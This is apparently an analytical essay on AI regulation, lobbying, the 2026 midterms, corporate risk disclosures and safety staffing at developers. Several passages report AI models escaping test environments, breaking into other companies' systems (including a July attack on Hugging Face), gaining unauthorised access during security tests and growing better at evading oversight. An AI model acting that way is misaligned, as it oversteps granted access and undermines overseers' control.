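The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. State assemblymember Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, had worked in technology. Like SB 1047, the bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An industry alliance that included Meta and IBM called the bill unworkable.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the RAISE Act. More than 150 parents asked her to sign it unchanged, but she proposed replacing most of it with text from California's AI law. On 12 December, Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy, ran the headline "Hochul guts the RAISE Act". About a week later, she signed the bill after agreeing on amendments with the legislature.

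| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model | Broadly the same |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Largest fine before amendment | – | $10 million, then $30 million |
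| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither law prohibits a company from releasing a dangerous model.

Hochul did not give companies everything they wanted. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gained an office to oversee developers. She also had a reasonable argument for copying California, since following one set of rules costs companies less than following two, but that does not explain why New York cut its fines by 90%. The amendments fit Culpepper's account, because few people who had heard of the RAISE Act would have known what its fines were.

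### Europe's delay

European companies won more time to comply with the EU AI Act. The Act, which came into force in 2024, was due to impose duties from August 2026 on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay in November. The new dates are December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

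Lobbying was one of several reasons for the postponement. The bodies that write technical standards had fallen behind, so companies would have had to comply before knowing exactly how. The Trump administration had also complained about European technology rules. More than a hundred civil society groups objected to the changes, but it is hard to create a public controversy over a postponed deadline for rules on hiring software.

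The Commission left the duties on frontier developers in place. Since August 2025, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have had to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The delay was therefore a bigger loss for people worried about biased hiring decisions than for those worried about human extinction.

### Federal attempts to block state laws

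American companies have tried to replace state laws with a single, lighter national standard. The volume of state legislation is a real difficulty for them. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Opponents reply that blocking state laws before Congress passes a good national one would leave most AI development without rules.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The ban was one provision in a budget bill of about a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she had not known that it contained the ban. Child-safety groups, state attorneys general and Republican governors then made the ban a public issue, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The vote is a strong example of business losing once an issue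 draws public attention.

Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn to pass it, as part of the annual defence bill. When this failed too, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, an essay on Schneier on Security, argues that the order defied voters in both Democratic and Republican states. Majorities in both parties wanted strict regulation.

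A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht compares the order to a cheque that Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote and his allies then had to cash. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for national legislation that focused on overriding state rules.

The December order barred officials from proposing to override state laws on child safety. This exception is evidence that public concern limited what the administration would attempt, because parents had made child safety a politically risky subject. The order made no exception for state laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, which nobody had made politically risky in the same way.

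### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network said it had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

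Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections, although such a gift can free other donors' money for that purpose. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

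Leading the Future borrowed its method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. The method is to build a large fund, spend heavily against a few opponents and give smaller amounts to friendly candidates in both parties. This can influence even lawmakers the group never attacks, if they fear being next. The activists in Baron and Diermeier's model use the same kind of threat against companies.

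Bores was Leading the Future's first target. He and Wiener announced runs for Congress in the same week of October 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reported that many of Leading the Future's backers despised Wiener for his two bills. In the June 2026 primary for New York's 12th District, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and he came second.

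The defeat shows little about what voters thought of AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and the losing side had more funding. Leading the Future could still claim to have defeated one of the country's most prominent advocates of AI regulation. But its advertising also drew attention to the subject. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that a year of industry fundraising had made AI a more visible issue for voters, which makes it harder for companies to influence policy quietly.

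### How to read the win rates

Both networks did well in the primaries. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two did not yet have a result, according to CNBC. Public First had taken part in 11 races and lost only the one involving Bores.

A group's win rate is better evidence of how it chooses candidates than of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake's results. Fairshake claimed to have supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to losing campaigns.

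*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported the day after the election that candidates backed by either industry's super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) puts cryptocurrency groups' spending at $170.5 million. AI groups spent $79 million, so these losses are mostly evidence about cryptocurrency spending.

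Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election that autumn, largely in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Sledge attributes the industry's retreat to public anger. AI groups had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had money to spend. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it held $31.5 million in the summer, and it still had more than $20 million after the election. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The retreat is good evidence that public opinion affected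 how companies' backers spent their political money, but not that it affected how companies developed AI.

Republicans did badly almost everywhere, and most of those supported by either the AI industry's network or the pro-safety network lost. This weakens the claim that voters were punishing candidates for taking money from the AI industry.

### Whether AI decided votes

Hardly any voters named AI as their most important issue. Before the election, Hashim and colleagues concluded that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI. They thought it would play a small part by adding to worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption. After the results, Hashim still judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

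In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, published in Time, Chow (2026) wrote that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Representative Lori Trahan (2026) argued that voters supported AI guardrails. Trahan is a Democrat who co-wrote a federal AI bill, so she has an interest in that conclusion.

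The best evidence for an effect is what candidates chose to talk about. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis which found that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Hashim and colleagues report that the Democratic committee for House races mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battlegrounds. Candidates pay for advertisements because they expect them to work, but they can be wrong about what moves voters. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, but most of the messages were about data centres and tax breaks.

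Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small number of voters who feel strongly can matter, though the arithmetic supports this only in very close races. If AI made 0.5% of voters switch from one party to the other, the gap between the parties would change by one percentage point. Democrats won many seats by a wide range of margins, so an effect of this size could have decided only a few of them.

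A fairer test would check whether Democrats gained more in districts where candidates advertised about AI than in similar districts where they did not. Even this would not fully isolate the message's effect, because candidates would have chosen where to use it.

Voters were much clearer on data centres alone, where opponents won 40 of 41 ballot measures. A ballot measure covers one subject, so people don't have to rank it above the cost of living. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) describes an early consensus that AI decided few votes but that the fight over data centres was fierce enough to change policy.

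### What the new Congress may do

An issue can influence laws without deciding the election. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill on frontier AI in early 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks it will go further and override fewer state laws than the FRONTIER Act, the bill Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. His reasons are that Democrats have large majorities, Republicans are more willing to defy Trump after a heavy defeat, and members are less afraid of the industry's super PACs.

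His forecast may be too confident, because even a large majority has to agree on details, where companies have done best. Smith (2026) is more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writing that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Leicht had advised campaigners to prepare for the months right after the midterms, because the next primaries would soon make compromise harder.

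If a strong law passes, campaigners will deserve some credit for having proposals ready and making regulation popular, but less for the majority that passed it, which came mainly from voters with other concerns.

### President Trump's change of tone

Any new law also needs Trump's signature, unless two-thirds of each house vote to override his veto. On 14 September 2026, at the height of the news about a possible slowdown, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

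Trump still opposed strong regulation. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

Several things could have changed his tone in those two months. Models had broken into outside systems, company leaders were asking for limits, most voters wanted safety rules, and his party was heading for defeat. Public opinion is the most plausible reason, because the security incidents were already known when he used the word "hoax". However, if his party's defeat had changed his mind about regulation, he could have said so in his statement of 19 November, after the election.

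Hashim suggests that Trump might still sign a bill, because he hates losing and may replace the advisers who recommended his current policy. A president who accepts guardrails in general could also agree to a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. Companies might prefer such a law to the ones they face now.

### What legal duties have changed

Regulators can change an AI product quickly when an existing law applies. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy information and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. The changes cost OpenAI little, and it was losing the Italian market until it made them. The privacy law was already years old, so no awareness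 campaign was needed.

The newer laws on frontier models have had a weaker effect on what companies do. California's law clearly increased paperwork. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, days before the law took effect. The law also requires companies to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. Neither requirement sets how many people a developer must employ on safety, and companies rarely publish those numbers, so any effect on staffing is hard to see from outside.

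Since the start of 2026, SB 53 has also made it illegal for a developer to ignore its own published framework, which previously would only have meant breaking a promise. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that it had followed the framework and that the wording was ambiguous.

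This duty may also be a reason for the slowdown in August that OpenAI's framework called for. The fine can't have mattered much, because OpenAI takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. But the company was about to sell shares, so a public finding that it had broken a safety law would have been far more damaging.

Only much larger fines would make the penalty itself a reason to delay a model. SB 53 also lets developers weaken a framework before it becomes inconvenient, if they publish the new version with an explanation within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect.

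SB 53 also did not clearly cover that summer's incidents. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it if someone dies or is injured. Other kinds of incident must be reported only if they involve a catastrophic risk. An incident in which a model leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers may not fit any of these definitions. The public learned of the July attack because the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it.

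The EU's rules for AI developers have had mixed results so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta refused. Companies' average transparency score fell during 2025, even though the rules took effect that August. It is too early to judge the rules' effect, because the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026 and older models have until 2027 to comply.

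The expectation of laws may have influenced companies more than the laws themselves. Meta improved its safety framework as American and European deadlines approached, although it had other reasons to do so. Companies that expect regulation also have a reason to ask for rules they can accept, and Hashim predicts that they will soften their opposition now that Democrats control Congress.

New York's law will provide a better test of reporting from January 2027. If developers then start telling the state about escapes and break-ins within 72 hours, without waiting for a victim to speak first, the law will have changed how they report incidents in a way that publicity alone did not.

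## Company filings, spending and staff accounts

Most large American companies now tell investors that AI could harm their business, but few explain what they are doing about it. Frontier developers publish too little about their safety spending for outsiders to tell whether campaigns have raised it. Employees have sometimes changed a company's plans, most famously at Google in 2018, although Google later withdrew part of what it had conceded.

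### AI risk in annual reports

American listed companies must tell investors every year about anything that could seriously damage the business. In 2023, 12% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, named AI as one of these risks. By 2025 the share was 72%, according to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025). Researchers found similar growth in other groups of companies.

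| Companies | Earlier share mentioning AI risk | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 12% in 2023 | 72% in 2025 |
| All American companies that file annual reports | About 6% in 2022 | 43% in 2024 |
| British listed companies | About 3% in 2020 | 41% in 2025 |

The figures for all American filers come from *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a Maastricht University study of about 7,000 reports a year. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* summarises the study's main result. The British figures come from *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which used language models to read annual reports.

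The rise in AI disclosures began at the same time as the first wave of public warnings, but companies were also starting to use AI much more, which gave them more to disclose. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found a similar rise at large European companies after 2023, mostly at banks, manufacturers, and communications and IT firms.

S&P 500 companies named damage to reputation more often than any other risk, at 38%. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) lists the causes they had in mind as privacy, false answers, bias and competition. These concerns give a bank, for example, a reason to test its chatbot, but no obvious reason to ask how its supplier would control a much more capable model.

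Few companies discuss AI risk in detail. *The AI Risk Observatory* counted a disclosure as substantive if it described a specific way AI could cause harm, together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Only 4.3% of British reports met this standard in 2025, or about one in ten of those that mentioned AI risk. The latter proportion has stayed about the same for years, so substantive disclosures have grown roughly as fast as mentions of the risk. Hardly any companies reported harm that had already happened.

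### Why companies disclose

Companies have a legal reason to mention AI risk even if they change nothing. A US law protects them from some investor lawsuits over wrong forecasts if they gave meaningful warnings. The Pomerantz Monitor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that vague warnings are not enough. The US securities regulator has told companies to be more accurate about AI risks. A company also looks careless if it leaves out a risk that its competitors mention.

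In *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, a lawyer's commentary on the S&P 500 figures, Lee thinks the rise should not be dismissed as legal caution, because the risks that companies choose to highlight are revealing. Those risks probably do show what managers worry about. But specific warnings also give the best legal protection, so a cautious lawyer would list the dangers in detail too. A description of new controls is better evidence of changed practice, since a company that invents a control risks a lawsuit for misleading investors.

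Surveys of executives suggest that law and profit drive AI governance more than public concern does. In a McKinsey survey described in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, about two-thirds of organisations said the EU's data protection law influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and about four in ten named the EU AI Act. The question covered only regulations, so the answers can't show how much public opinion mattered by comparison. In 2025, nearly six in ten American business leaders told the consultancy PwC that responsible AI practices improved returns and efficiency.

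Executives may also underestimate how worried people are. The consultancy EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 2025, and 63% thought their customers saw AI much as they did. In a separate EY survey, consumers were about twice as worried as the executives about many risks. EY and PwC both sell advice on AI governance, so both benefit from finding either a problem or a profitable solution. If EY is right, some companies have not yet noticed the public concern that campaigners hope will influence them.

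### Public priorities and company reports

Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* compares what Americans want from companies that use AI with what those companies publish. The organisation, which ranks companies on responsible business practices, asked 2,012 adults in March 2026 to choose the most and least important of several AI issues. The top three were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. People ranked AI's benefits for health, education and engineering above worries about jobs and the environment.

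Just Capital read the AI disclosures of six giant cloud companies and 104 others that it rates highly. Only 16 of the 110 mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation, 27 mentioned human oversight and 37 mentioned privacy. Half disclosed that their board had a role in overseeing AI risk. That risk can include falling behind competitors as well as hurting customers, so the figure is weak evidence of their priorities.

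The comparison would miss any protection against deception that a company doesn't write about. But Just Capital chose companies with good disclosure records, so the average company probably publishes even less. Just Capital also found that, among 933 American companies, the share that promised never to sell customers' data fell 3.5% over a year. Privacy is one of the public's top concerns about AI, and a promise not to sell data costs a company money. If companies were responding strongly to public concern, the share should have risen.

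### Safety staff, money and computing power at developers

Some critics want AI developers to spend much more on safety. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that safety accounted for 1% to 3% of AI publications, and asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, fewer than three a month in total. Published papers are a poor measure of effort because companies keep some safety research secret.

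Counts of safety staff depend heavily on who is included. A narrow count includes only people who study how to control advanced AI. A broad one adds people who protect computer systems, block fraud or test products. Companies would pay for much of this additional work anyway. In the invented example below, a developer could truthfully say that the share of its staff working on safety had grown, and a critic could truthfully say that it had halved.

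| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Research on controlling advanced AI | 50 | 100 |
| Security, abuse prevention and product testing | 50 | 500 |
| Safety share, narrow count | 5% | 2.5% |
| Safety share, broad count | 10% | 15% |

The few available figures suggest that safety staffing fell at OpenAI and grew at Google DeepMind. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI employees working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The same month, Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. That growth followed the first wave of public letters, but the whole industry was hiring at the time.

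In 2026, OpenAI put more computing power into monitoring and Anthropic reportedly moved product engineers to safety work, but both did so after their models had broken into outside systems.

Staff numbers may soon matter less than computing power as a measure of safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in October that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A company could then do more safety research without hiring anyone, or keep its safety team and give it too few chips to do much. OpenAI broke its promise to give safety research a fifth of its computing power, which shows why outsiders would need regular figures to know how much a company provides. Campaigners could ask developers to publish these figures.

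### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, has an unusually long section on risk. The section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

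The length of a filing's risk section is a bad guide to how dangerous a company thinks its product is. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had one of 50,400 words. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the finance professor Jay Ritter, who says that sprawling lists are common in such filings.

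Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards, and that its models were getting better at evading oversight. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

In its SEC filing, Anthropic began its sentence on extinction with "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", without saying outright that it believed in the danger (ABC News quotes the full sentence in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Seven weeks earlier, its alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down both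 the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business.

In the filing, Anthropic describes public opinion as a threat to its business. It warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could cause "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" for the whole industry, and that controversy over data centres could lead to new rules and charges. This is good evidence that managers, or at least their lawyers, see a link between public anger and the company's profits. By contrast, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* notes that SpaceX's filing earlier in the year did not focus on public sentiment, though it mentioned that users or advertisers might object to sexual images made with Grok.

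Speaking up for safety may please the public but anger the president, so a developer can also face pressure in the opposite direction. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, describes the company's warning that its public positions on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts.

Anthropic's plans changed less than a reader of its warnings might expect. Mowshowitz reads the company's IPO filing as keeping to Amodei's September position that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends on having the best models. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing covers little of what could happen to people other than investors. That focus is in line with the law, since a prospectus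 is meant to protect people who buy shares.

Shareholders who want Anthropic to do more or less on safety will have limited power. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose most of the board, so other investors can't easily replace managers for spending too much on safety. Investors persuaded by campaigners can't outvote the founders either, so they would have to rely on threatening to sell their shares or to stop buying more.

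### What AI researchers think

Researchers are a promising audience for campaigners, because developers need them and many already want more work on safety. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, about 70% said society should give AI safety research more priority.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts about the reasons for their views. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated such risks, so at least a fifth held both views. Field describes two broad outlooks, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may not be able to control.

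Many of the experts had never studied the main arguments, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Field concludes that communicators should start by explaining the basic concepts. That could help, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so teaching the concepts might change fewer minds than the correlation suggests.

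In Field's survey, industry researchers and engineers leaned towards agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 3.6 on a five-point scale). But they mostly rejected the claim that safety work wastes time and slows important progress (1.9). Colleagues who want better testing may therefore not need to convince them of the risk of extinction first. These averages come from fewer than 20 people, and only one in ten of the experts Field invited took part.

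Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software pioneer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article on AI misuse that did not mention extinction. With fewer than 30 readers per text, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences in how persuasive the texts were. A developer's own staff might also react differently from the participants, since they know more about the models and have more to lose.

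### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. More than a thousand academics supported them. On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

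Only about 5% of the workforce protested, so a determined minority can be enough to sway a company. The timing and subject of the announcement leave little doubt that the protest caused it. Google also gave up valuable work. The first contract was worth at least $9 million, and internal emails suggested that the work could grow to $250 million a year. However, even $250 million was less than 0.2% of the company's 2018 revenue, and losing scarce AI researchers could have cost more.

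Other contractors continued the project, and Google kept other military work. In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Two of its senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition.

By 2024, Google's staff had lost influence. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, again about 5% of the workforce, signed a letter that year asking the company to end its military contracts, and Google did not agree. Google had dismissed about 50 employees that spring after protests over a contract with Israel. The later protesters got less publicity, technology jobs were harder to find, and competitors were more eager for military work. Any of these could explain why the same share of employees achieved less. No law or contract required Google to keep its promise about weapons, either.

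### People who left in 2026

Several people who left AI companies in early 2026, months before Jacob Coxon did, described commercial or political pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in February that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its plans to put advertising in ChatGPT, because she feared it would exploit what people had told the chatbot in confidence. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, left in March over the Pentagon deal.

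Former employees' accounts are valuable because employees see decisions that outsiders do not. But Sharma's account was too general to check, and Hitzig and Kalinowski objected to decisions that were already public. People who leave are also more likely to be unhappy than those who stay, who have jobs and shares to protect. Dated internal documents about a rushed test or a refused request for computing power would be stronger evidence of a company's priorities than either group's general impressions.

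### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Leaving deprives a developer of scarce skills and signals to the public that something is wrong. Safety staff who stay may make a company look more responsible than it is, and staying does not guarantee results. OpenAI, for example, broke its promise of computing power for safety work.

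The usual objection to leaving is that it removes pressure from inside. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when the members who care most about an organisation's faults leave first, few people remain to complain. A developer could replace its departing safety staff with people who worry less. More than 1,200 employees could sign the July statement on slowing development because they still worked in the industry. Coxon's warning was easier to believe because senior people at Anthropic agreed with it.

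A credible threat to leave may work better than leaving. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Altman returned within five days. Because the employees had not yet resigned, the company could still keep them by giving in. However, they wanted to reverse a board decision rather than slow development, and a planned share sale gave many of them a financial reason to sign. A small safety team would have much less power unless the engineers who train the models joined its threat.

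Whether it is better to stay or leave depends on the job. Someone who can stop a dangerous release may do more good by staying. Someone who mainly helps to build more capable models, and whose objections managers ignore, has a stronger reason to leave. Employees could also agree to leave together if the company broke a particular promise, which would preserve the threat of resignation and make ignoring it more damaging to the company.

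### Whether extinction warnings serve the companies

Some critics think companies benefit from warnings about extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI with tobacco. In 1953, cigarette makers decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future dangers, which makes documented harms such as discrimination look small and suggests that only the people who built the technology can control it. Such warnings can also work as advertising, because a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful.

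Kayser-Bril's best evidence is a change in how officials described AI risk. In 2016 and 2021, American and European officials' lists of AI risks did not include the collapse of society. By September 2023, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the statement on extinction that company heads had signed, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Executives may simply have noticed that warnings of extinction influenced officials, so his argument doesn't require a conspiracy.

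Internal documents would be the best proof, and lawsuits against AI companies could expose them, as lawsuits in the 1990s exposed the tobacco companies' private plans. Without such documents, researchers could check whether executives talk more about extinction when rules on present harms are close to being adopted, whether customers and investors pay more after a warning, and whether developers support strict rules that mainly burden their rivals.

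Some evidence supports the advertising claim. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", and Ortutay describes AI's enormous risk and potential as the company's main selling point. But Anthropic used its most cautious language about extinction in the document meant to sell its shares. If fear of extinction attracted investors, that would have been the place to emphasise it. Warnings that a model is good at hacking differ because they also show customers that it is capable.

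The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is weaker for the public than for politicians. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines did not make people less concerned about present harms. The European Commission did delay rules on AI in hiring and credit while keeping those on frontier developers, which fits Kayser-Bril's account. But it proposed the delay more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and the companies that had asked for a delay complained mainly about cost and complexity. Concern about future dangers also helped put duties on the largest models into the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that raising such concern was a strategy to protect those models' developers.

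Developers' actions fit the explanation that they support regulation in general but resist the parts that would cost them money. This is simpler than the explanation that they want regulation to burden their rivals, in which case they should have welcomed strict laws. Altman asked the US Senate for licences for powerful models in May 2023, but OpenAI also lobbied to weaken the AI Act and, like Google and Meta, opposed California's SB 1047. The later state laws fall mainly on large developers, not on their smaller rivals. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of presenting itself as a supporter of oversight while opposing independent agencies and enforcement before harm occurs. That would be hypocritical, but a company that wanted to exclude rivals through regulation would usually ask for more enforcement.

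Low public trust is another reason to doubt that the warnings are good publicity, but companies may still have tried to use them that way and failed.

Legal risk is a better argument against the claim that companies warn about AI only to look powerful. A warning in a prospectus can protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, but a lawyer for someone injured by its product could use the same warning as evidence that managers knew of the danger. A company that only wanted to look powerful could publicize its benchmark scores without taking that risk.

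The objection also explains executives' warnings better than those of people who have left. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Coxon's warning led Senator Bernie Sanders to promise a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. A developer preparing to sell shares would not have wanted that publicity.
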